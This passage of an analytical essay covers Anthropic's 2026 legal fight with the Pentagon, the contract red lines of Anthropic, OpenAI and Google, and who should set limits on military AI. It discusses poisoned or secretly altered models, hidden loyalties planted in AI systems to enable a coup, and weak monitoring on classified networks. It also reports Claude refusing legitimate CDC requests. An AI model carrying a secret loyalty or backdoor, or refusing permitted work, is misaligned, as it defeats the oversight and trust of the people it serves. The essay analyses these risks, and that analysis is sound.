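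More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking Google to adopt the same two limits for Gemini, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

Another letter came from groups that organise workers across the industry, including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Alphabet Workers Union (Alphabet is Google's parent company) and No Tech for Apartheid. No Tech for Apartheid campaigns against Google's and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government, so its objection to such work extends beyond the United States, whereas Anthropic's rule covers only domestic surveillance.

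Tech workers also signed a letter asking for the designation to be reversed. People could support that request without taking a position on the red lines. Even someone who thought Anthropic should have accepted "any lawful use" could believe the government was wrong to punish it for refusing.

### The legal briefs

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and its supporters were more varied than the letters' signatories. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that they filed fifteen briefs for the company in the Washington appeals court on 22 April alone. (These are amicus briefs, in which people outside a case offer the judges their views.) Among those who filed were:

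- 149 former judges;
- former heads of the armed services, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary;
- Catholic theologians and ethicists;
- the digital-rights group EFF, which had criticised Project Maven in 2018, together with the libertarian Cato Institute;
- the Foundation for American Innovation, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel;
- employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

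Anthropic (2026) filed its own main brief that day and told the judges that nobody had yet supported the Pentagon. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported it the next day.

The supporters' arguments were mostly about the government's conduct. In March, two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, asked the court to hear their case for suspending the label while the lawsuit continued (*Unopposed Motion*, 2026). In California, trade associations for government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the Pentagon could do the same to their members without findings or proper process. A group of four trade associations led by TechNet backed Anthropic in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

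A brief filed in California by 38 employees of major AI companies came closest to an argument about safety. They wrote that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people best placed to understand how AI could lead to "catastrophic misuse". Safety researchers therefore have a reason to care about the lawsuit whatever the contract says, because a company that fears losing its government business may keep quiet about faults in its models.

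The organisations most closely associated with the two groups mostly stayed out of the Washington case. The docket lists no brief from the AI Now Institute or the Distributed AI Research Institute on the critics' side, or from the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety on the safety researchers' side. People who disagreed about whether armies should use Claude at all could still join the same brief about free speech or fair procedure.

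### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice, in different courts, because the two letters it received from the Pentagon on 4 March relied on different laws (law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, which Congress passed to protect sensitive military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
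| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the label and Trump's ban | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, the government's case depended on Michael's four-page memo of 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company gave it new data.

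Anthropic produced evidence that it can't alter a deployed Claude, shut it down, or see what the Pentagon asks it. The deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered nothing to rebut this. By the summer, its lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and they conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

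That left the Pentagon's distrust of the company, which Michael had traced largely to Anthropic's statements in the press. Judge Lin therefore concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also ruled that the company should have had a chance to respond before the penalty took effect. In her view, Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which involves sabotage by an "adversary", and Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

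The timing also counted against the Pentagon. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Before then, officials had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a top secret clearance, and the Pentagon had recorded no concerns about its supply chain. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

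Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and she did not order it to keep using Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with her that judges may review national security decisions. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

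The Washington judges were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April, during the war with Iran, they weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets its AI. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the label. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

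Those two judges formed the majority in September. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a national security risk under the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas's main reason, quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" so that Claude wouldn't perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

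Both safety researchers and critics had supplied material for this argument. Safety researchers study hidden backdoors because nobody can look inside a large model and be sure what it will do, and Khlaaf and her co-authors had warned in 2024 that a military buyer couldn't detect poisoned training data. But these worries apply equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so excluding companies on these grounds alone would leave the Pentagon with no suppliers. Anthropic differed from the others only in that it had said it wouldn't allow certain uses.

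Katsas could reply that a supplier's unwillingness is relevant. Anthropic had said that separating Claude from its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created the company, and it trains its commercial models to refuse some requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and the government cited this in court. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice.

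A company can therefore see a refusal it trains into a model as a safeguard, while the army using the model sees it as sabotage. But a refusal that a supplier announces in its contract is very different from one it hides in the model. The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic had hidden any limits, only that it had stated them openly.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse based the prediction on three major cases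 since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

By the start of December, Lin's ruling had removed the label under Section 3252 and blocked most agencies named in the case from carrying out Trump's ban. But the label under the 2018 law remained, and it is enough by itself for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work.

### The same side for different reasons

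Many critics and safety researchers opposed the government's punishment of Anthropic, whether or not they agreed about the contract. Some in both groups also praised the company for standing firm. Even Hanna and colleagues, who told their readers that Anthropic was no hero, thought its resistance noteworthy.

Amodei's argument against autonomous warfare was that Claude isn't reliable enough yet. A better model could remove that objection. It wouldn't satisfy the signers of the 2018 pledge, many of them safety researchers, who said that nobody should delegate the decision to kill to a machine. It also wouldn't satisfy the critics who object to the speed and scale of AI targeting. Many of the people who defended Amodei, both critics and safety researchers, had stronger reasons for this red line than the one he gave.

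The ban on mass surveillance divided the groups more clearly. Safety researchers who worry about power concentration have a particular reason to fear a government that watches its own citizens. Critics share that fear, but many want the same protection for people abroad, whom Anthropic's terms left open to intelligence collection.

Michael's email of 4 March suggests the dispute might have ended differently. If he and Amodei had signed that draft with some version of the two limits, Anthropic would have kept supplying Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. Safety researchers who had defended the company because of those limits would have had much less to object to. But No Tech for Apartheid and the groups that called in June for AI companies to stop supplying the kill chain would still have opposed the contract.

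## Do the contracts bring oversight or unaccountable power?

Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over two limits it could not enforce. In the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that both limits existed only as written terms. The limits in the contracts Anthropic's rivals signed deserve the same scrutiny. A clause restrains an army only if it creates a duty, someone outside the army has a say in what it means, someone can detect a breach, and a breach has consequences.

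### What the clauses rule out

Nobody has published a complete contract for AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic described its terms in court. OpenAI published some of its clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it posted on 28 February and amended on 2 March. Most of what outsiders know about Google's terms, agreed in late April, comes from The Information.

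| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | "Shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
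| Does it bind? | Yes | Yes, but with large qualifications | Probably not |
| Who interprets it? | Both parties | Mainly the Pentagon, whose own policy sets the weapons limit | The Pentagon |
| Who can detect a breach? | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and, by its own account, OpenAI | The Pentagon, as far as anyone has reported |
| What follows a breach? | Anthropic can withhold new models but can't switch off a delivered one | OpenAI can end the contract | No reported remedy |

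In a contract, "shall not" creates a duty, and a party that ignores it is in breach, while "should not" usually expresses an expectation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary US government purchases, has long defined "shall" as the imperative and "should" as a course to follow "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". The Pentagon's lawyers know this convention, although the Pentagon often buys AI under agreements that fall outside the rulebook.

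Google's clause, as quoted by The Next Web, begins with "is not intended for". This wording is weaker still, because a customer can use a product in a way its maker didn't intend without breaking any promise. According to The Decoder, the agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions, and legal experts thought its safety clauses were unenforceable. Tom's Hardware adds that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

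This is a pity, because Google's clause is the only one of the three that mentions target selection, the use that critics worry about most. But even if the clause were binding, an officer's approval of each name on a list might count as "appropriate human oversight". The phrase may also apply to surveillance, in which case the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervised it.

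OpenAI's surveillance clause prohibits only using the model "intentionally" for surveillance. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information, which intelligence agencies call incidental collection, and asked whether the new contracts permitted it. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March helps because it bans the "deliberate tracking" of Americans, even with data bought from brokers. But an analyst who searches a million phone records for one foreign agent could say that tracking everybody else was not deliberate.

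The amendment may also have given OpenAI something close to a ban on bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. Anthropic asked for that ban and the Pentagon refused, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered other companies terms he had not offered Anthropic.

OpenAI's weapons clause has a bigger gap, because it applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Warren notes that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The clause may therefore forbid only what the Pentagon's own policy already forbids, and the Pentagon can change that policy without asking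 Congress.

OpenAI responds that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without one. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the matter.

A military unit could buy phone location data for an American city and ask a model which phones were near a protest outside a military base, and where those phones spend the night. Anthropic's terms would probably prohibit this as mass surveillance of Americans, but the company wouldn't find out. OpenAI's terms appear to prohibit it too, unless the unit can argue that it was looking for a foreign agent and that the protesters were incidental. Google's terms might allow it as long as a captain reads the results.

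### What a classified network hides

When a business uses an AI model, its requests usually pass through computers that the supplier runs or can monitor. The supplier can scan requests for misuse, suspend an account or change the model overnight. On a classified network, the supplier hands over a copy of the model, and the government or its contractors run it on computers cut off from the public internet. The requests contain secret intelligence, so only people with a clearance and a reason to see them may read the logs.

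Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, shows how little information gets back to the developer. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Any record of possible misuse therefore belongs to the institution it would embarrass. The same secrecy would keep Anthropic from noticing signs that the model was deceiving its users.

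Anthropic relied on this lack of control in court, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The lack of control also meant that the company had to trust the Pentagon to respect the red lines.

OpenAI claims to have solved this problem. Its models stay in the cloud, and it keeps control of the "safety stack" (the filters and other checks around the model). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If the arrangement works as described, it improves on Anthropic's because somebody outside the government could notice a breach.

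A filter that checks the text of requests may miss misuse, because a request to summarise the messages from forty phones looks the same whether the phones belong to militants or reporters. An employee who did recognise misuse could not lawfully describe it to the public or to most colleagues. OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract, but President Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block a system on which American forces depend.

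OpenAI also argues that a cloud model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. That is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does less to rule out a model in a data centre choosing the target before takeoff.

### What the lawsuit uncovered

For some of the contracts, even these details came out only through a lawsuit. The Pentagon bought these models through "other transaction agreements", flexible deals that Poulson explains the government doesn't have to list on its public spending website. He also reports that the Trump administration has begun closing off anonymous access to another database, which had been the main public source on more than $100 billion of military AI contracts.

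The 400 pages that The Intercept obtained cover the four prototype contracts of July 2025 and some later amendments. All four companies agreed to refine their models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend thought this cast doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI announced later. The wording is suggestive, but "autonomous systems" could also include things that aren't weapons, such as self-driving supply trucks.

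The most disputed passage appears in a draft or final amendment to OpenAI's contract, depending on whom one believes. It required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes what happened when its reporters asked about this:

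- A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told them to disregard the confirmation.
- OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the language, that the company had rejected it, and that the executed agreement did not contain it.
- A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing".
- Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, with no definite date.

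OpenAI may well be right. Both parties to the contract now give the same account, and the company said publicly in February that it would not supply a model with its "guardrails off". But the request was for executed contracts only, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. Another document, which both parties signed on 6 February, records that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number.

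The final version could settle this, but the government has blacked out the relevant text. The amendment of 27 February, which put OpenAI's models on classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, but nothing under it is legible. Its "System Oversight" section, also fully blacked out, would probably show whether OpenAI can verify that its red lines are respected. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their classified agreements, so its absence means little.

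The Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model shouldn't refuse legitimate work. A military analyst has to ask about explosives and ambushes, and a commercial model may refuse for no good reason, as Claude did with some of the Centers for Disease Control's requests. Claude Gov was built to suit government work. But the phrase doesn't distinguish foolish refusals from those the supplier should insist on, so a model that refused nothing would score best.

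### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. *AI vs. the pentagon*, a newsletter essay last updated on 1 March, repeats press reports that the forces used Claude in the operation and that somebody at Anthropic was unhappy about it. A footnote adds that several people at the company called the complaint story a fake leak to the news site Semafor. The writer could not tell who was right.

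The court record does not confirm that the military used Claude in Venezuela. The Anthropic executive whose questions Emil Michael complained about had been talking to a company that supplies the military with software, but neither Lin's account nor the passages she quotes name the operation. The government has said that its forces used Claude in some operation, but accounts of what the model did in Venezuela, if anything, come only from press reports.

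The reports about Iran are more specific. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of the country, including for "target identification". The Internet Governance Project states, without giving evidence, that the Pentagon used Claude in the attack of 28 February, less than a day after Trump's ban. Such use would not have broken the ban, which gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The military confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reported.

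On the first day of that war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, and he said he did not know. There is no reason to think he was hiding anything, since Anthropic can't see the requests. To find out, it would have had to ask the Pentagon and trust the answer.

Nobody has shown that Claude was involved in the strike on the school. But even if it had picked out the building, Anthropic's terms would probably have allowed it. The red lines cover surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare, and a strike approved by a human is neither. This is the clearest example of the critics' complaint that the red lines leave out the people most likely to die, in this case the children. It also weakens the idea that a careful supplier can serve as a moral check on the army, because the supplier may not learn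 what it has helped to do.

### The state's own overseers

A defender of "any lawful use" can reply that oversight was never the supplier's job, and that the American state already has people to do it who have far better access. Military lawyers can see classified plans and advise commanders before a strike. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and interview staff. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and withhold money. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon tests new Claude models by comparing their answers with those of earlier models and humans.

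On paper, government oversight is much stronger than anything in the companies' contracts. An inspector general could read Claude Gov's risk scores, which Anthropic can never do. Khlaaf, who has little sympathy for the Pentagon, agrees with part of this argument. She told The Intercept that it was worrying to give private corporations power over decisions in war that "are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about guardrails.

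These overseers had been weakened by 2026. Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. A month later Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to orders, and in May he cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to about half its size. The inspector general's office kept some independence, and in December 2025 it found that Hegseth had broken Pentagon rules by sending sensitive details of strikes in Yemen from his own phone.

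Members of the US Senate (2026) complained in March that Hegseth's AI strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance and showed a "clear disregard" for legal oversight. Their main tool is legislation, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that efforts to pass safeguards had stalled. Campaigners' main hope was the annual defence bill.

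Congress could not read the contracts. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. Two months later, Warren wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text, and asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate" and how it checks targets that AI suggests. She also noted that the Pentagon cited usage as its evidence of success: 1.3 million staff had written tens of millions of prompts.

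A single senator's letter doesn't compel an answer, but a committee could, so the problem is partly Congress's lack of will as well as the Pentagon's lack of openness.

The courts have been better at getting information released than at supervising how the military uses AI. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed much of what the public knows about Claude Gov, and The Intercept's revealed much of what it knows about OpenAI's contract. But judges have considered only whom the Pentagon may punish, and not its choice of targets. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the appeals court held in September that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job.

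Outside the Pentagon, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. These tests can reveal what a model is able to do, but not how a military unit uses it.

The state has the access that suppliers lack, but in 2026 it made little visible use of that access, and the contracts did nothing obvious to help. A supplier could ask for terms that preserve the logs and guarantee an inspector's right to read them, without asking for a veto over operations. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, drafted a framework with audits of this sort, but Google signed its contract without it. OpenAI may have obtained something similar in the oversight section of its contract, though outsiders can't tell.

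### When nobody has to agree

Some safety researchers have a deeper worry about state power that doesn't depend on who is president. Leopold Aschenbrenner had counted on generals to keep a government AI project in check by refusing illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains why that check could disappear.

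A president who wants to ignore a court or cancel an election needs soldiers, police, intelligence analysts and many clerks, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do these people's jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

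Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. The leader of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that pass the military's tests and act on that loyalty only once they control weapons. A few officials or executives could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist.

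They propose that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Developers should write these rules into their models' specifications and their terms for government customers, and let outsiders audit the models for secret loyalties. Armed forces should buy from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough military AI to take over the country.

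The 2026 contracts have a mixed record when judged by these proposals. "Any lawful use" doesn't authorise a coup, which is illegal, but the executive decides first what is lawful, and a court may take months to rule otherwise. A soldier who doubts an order can refuse it immediately, and a model could too if its developer had trained it to. "Minimal refusal rates" should worry a safety researcher even if every current use is harmless, because the Pentagon would be replacing people who sometimes refuse with a system chosen for rarely refusing.

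Buying from eight companies helps with one of these dangers. If a chief executive planted a secret loyalty in one company's model, the others might expose or resist it. Buying from several helps much less against a president who lawfully commands all eight. The Pentagon says it fears that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude. This is in effect a fear of hidden loyalties, which *AI-Enabled Coups* treats as a real danger. That danger would justify testing every supplier's models for hidden behaviour.

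One weakness of the argument is that it depends on AI that can do nearly everything soldiers and officials do, and today's models can't. AI is further along in intelligence work, though, and an analyst who has lost the job to a model can't leak anything. Another weakness is that whoever writes the rules for a model that refuses illegal orders gains power. If a company writes them, the Pentagon's complaint about vetoes becomes more serious.

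Critics would add that human refusal has never protected everyone. Soldiers may refuse to fire on their own parliament, but they seldom refuse to bomb a foreign city, and the academics who protested against Project Maven objected to strikes that humans had approved. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about a small group breaking the law to take power, while the critics are mostly concerned with power that governments and companies already hold and use legally, for example to buy location data or track migrants. Spreading command of military AI among fifty officers would make a coup harder, but it would not protect a family on a target list that all fifty had approved.

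The two arguments still have more in common than the groups' old quarrel suggests. Both treat companies as a check on state power but also as a possible source of unaccountable power. *AI vs. the pentagon* nearly joins the arguments by calling the "more pressing AI alignment problem" sociopolitical. A safety researcher who fears a coup and a critic who fears a lawful airstrike would both want someone independent to read the Pentagon's logs.

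## Who should decide the limits on military use?

An inspector who reads the Pentagon's logs still needs rules to check them against. In the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's contract, some people wanted the elected government to set those rules, some wanted the company or its staff to set them, and others wanted them set by Congress or an international agreement.

### Elected leaders or company executives

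Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, wants the government to set the limits on military use. He said such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). In his view, anyone who thinks a defence company should set stricter limits than lawmakers do wants a "corporatocracy". He said Google's withdrawal from Project Maven pointed to a world in which technology executives had more power over foreign policy than the president.

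Wiblin relays Luckey's best example, the contract term "you cannot target innocent civilians". Almost everybody would agree to it, but somebody has to decide whether a baker who feeds a militia is a civilian, and whether a strike on the militia's truck outside his shop targets him. Including the term in the contract gives the supplier a say in those decisions. Luckey thinks "autonomous" and "defensive" are just as open to dispute. For instance, people could disagree about whether an American aircraft carrier is defensive when it sits off the coast of a country that regards the Americans as the aggressors.

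Luckey is right that red lines need interpretation, but so does the word "lawful". The law of armed conflict already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and applying it raises the same questions about the baker. Under "any lawful use", government lawyers alone answer those questions, whereas a supplier's clause lets the company disagree. The power this gives the company depends on what it can do when it disagrees. Anthropic couldn't switch off a model it had delivered, so its terms gave it much less control than Luckey suggests. Emil Michael's account of being told to phone the company for exceptions is better evidence for Luckey's side.

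Luckey also treats "elected leaders" as one body, but Congress never voted for "any lawful use". Pete Hegseth, who is unelected, put it in a memo. He answers to an elected president, but voters can't hold either man to account for contracts they aren't allowed to read.

Wiblin replies that Luckey confuses two ideas. Democracy, he argues, requires the public to choose its leaders and those leaders to make decisions about national security, but it doesn't require a private person to supply labour or products for any purpose, on the government's terms, "on pain of destruction". That is a good answer to what the Pentagon did to Anthropic, but Wiblin goes too far when he treats compulsion as a habit of undemocratic countries. Democracies have drafted soldiers, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act. Those powers differ from the Pentagon's action because legislatures granted them openly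 and set conditions on them.

Wiblin concedes to Luckey that soldiers would rather not depend on a supplier's moral qualms, and that the Pentagon may reasonably end the contract for this reason and find a company that is easier to work with. Judge Lin likewise wrote that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. That freedom also answers most of Luckey's complaint, because a company doesn't govern a customer that can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had an alternative within hours, when OpenAI signed.

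The complaint would be much stronger if every capable company refused, because companies that voters can't remove could then together deny the military something elected leaders wanted. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" were hoping for roughly this, at least for two uses. An engineer needs nobody's permission to refuse to work on targeting software, since that is a decision about her own labour. But if she asks her employer to withhold the software from the army, she is trying to decide for other people too, and the public has even less control over her than over her chief executive.

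Wiblin also suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits, as protection against a less scrupulous successor. Anthropic's contract is evidence against this, because it already contained the limits when Hegseth's department demanded their removal. A successor who dislikes a term can insist on a new contract, but would find it harder to get rid of a statute.

### A private rival to the state

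Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes an argument he calls "much more basic and brutal". In January, Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment* takes the comparison literally. The United States can bomb Iran but has to be far more careful with North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. If a private company built something that powerful and then dictated terms to the American military, Thompson argues, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company.

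Thompson grants that today's models are nowhere near this powerful, but Amodei himself says they are heading that way. Thompson therefore argues that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Wiblin's reply to this charge of naivety is that powerful governments may well crush companies that defy them, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. He thinks Thompson goes from describing how states behave to telling people to put up with it. Thompson later conceded part of this, telling TBPN, a technology talk show, that the essay "was not a normative article", that he wished he had said so in it, and that by "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to people with power. But he had told Anthropic in the essay to "align itself" with that reality, so Wiblin had not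 misread it.

Thompson's argument has a mixed record as a prediction so far. By December 2026, Anthropic was still in business, Amodei still ran it, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using one of its newer models. But in June the government had shown that it could take the company's best models off the market within hours. Thompson was writing about much more capable systems than today's, so a year of evidence can't refute him. A company that expects to build such systems would be foolish to ignore the risk he describes.

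His interview with TBPN also helps explain why such disputes are likely to recur. Nuclear weapons began as a government programme, so nobody had to ask who owned them. AI is so expensive to develop that a company has to sell it to everyone, and even a large military contract is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends on computing. The state is therefore a minor customer for a technology it may come to see as essential to its power.

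Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, expects the pressure to come from voters. At a conference in March, he warned that if AI companies take away white-collar jobs and also turn on the military, the left and the right will unite to nationalise them. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, points out that Karp had a business reason to worry. Palantir's military software runs on other companies' models, including Claude, and replacing Claude mid-contract would be expensive.

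Karp may be right about jobs, but there was little sign that spring that the public was united against companies that set limits on military use. And not everyone would see nationalisation as a punishment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for one, had argued for something close to it on safety grounds.

### What a supplier is qualified to judge

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven when Google's employees revolted against it. In February he wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic's position than he had been to Google's in 2018, according to *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026). He called Anthropic's red lines reasonable and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons.

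Shanahan mostly agreed with Anthropic about its product, which doesn't mean he thought companies should set policy. A manufacturer that warns that its brakes will fail above a certain speed isn't taking over anyone's authority, and a buyer who ignores the warning takes a known risk. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind. His objection to mass surveillance was different, because it would apply even if Claude did the job perfectly. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special expertise in how closely a government should watch its citizens.

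By this reasoning, a supplier has a strong claim to be heard on reliability. On other questions it has only the same claim as an ordinary citizen, though it also has the right not to sell. This doesn't settle how much unreliability is acceptable, a decision Khlaaf and West would leave to elected representatives and regulators.

### What the public said

Wiblin also replied to Luckey that the public seemed to want companies to set limits. He cited a survey by The Economist/YouGov (2026), which asked 1,563 American adults from 6 to 9 March which of two statements came closest to their view. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent chose the statement that AI companies "should be able to restrict" what the military does with their tools, 25 per cent chose the one that would let the military use AI tools "any way it wants", and 32 per cent weren't sure. The margin of error was 3.4 points.

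The poll's wording makes this weaker support than it looks. The Pentagon was asking for any lawful use, but the poll said "any way it wants", which sounds considerably worse. Respondents also could not say that Congress should decide. The overall figure also hides a deep partisan split. YouGov (2026) reported that Democrats favoured company limits by 64 per cent to 10, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24.

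Two other surveys asked similar questions at about the same time. One appears in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, and the other in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), from the polling firm Change Research.

| Survey | Who answered | Company may set limits | Military gets full use | Other answers |
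|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | 53% | 29% | 18% chose neither |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | 44% | 25% | 32% not sure |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | 42% | 17% | 23% wanted a compromise |

Company limits led in all three polls, so the result doesn't depend on one pollster's phrasing. Support was highest in the ITIF survey, which named domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as the uses a company might ban. Many of the voters who told Change Research they wanted something else asked for rules from Congress. One Republican compared Anthropic to a company that makes forks and forbids customers to use them right-handed.

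Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the advocacy group commissioned in the same week, asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refused to allow these two uses. Of those, 41 per cent chose negotiation, 12 per cent would force the company to allow them, and 16 per cent would ban it from doing business in the country. The poll did not offer the option of buying from another supplier, which Wiblin and Judge Lin both thought acceptable.

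People who would let a company set limits don't necessarily trust it to set them well. When ITIF asked respondents whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 22 per cent picked an independent scientific or ethics board, 14 per cent picked the military, and another 14 per cent picked AI companies. A quarter didn't know. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

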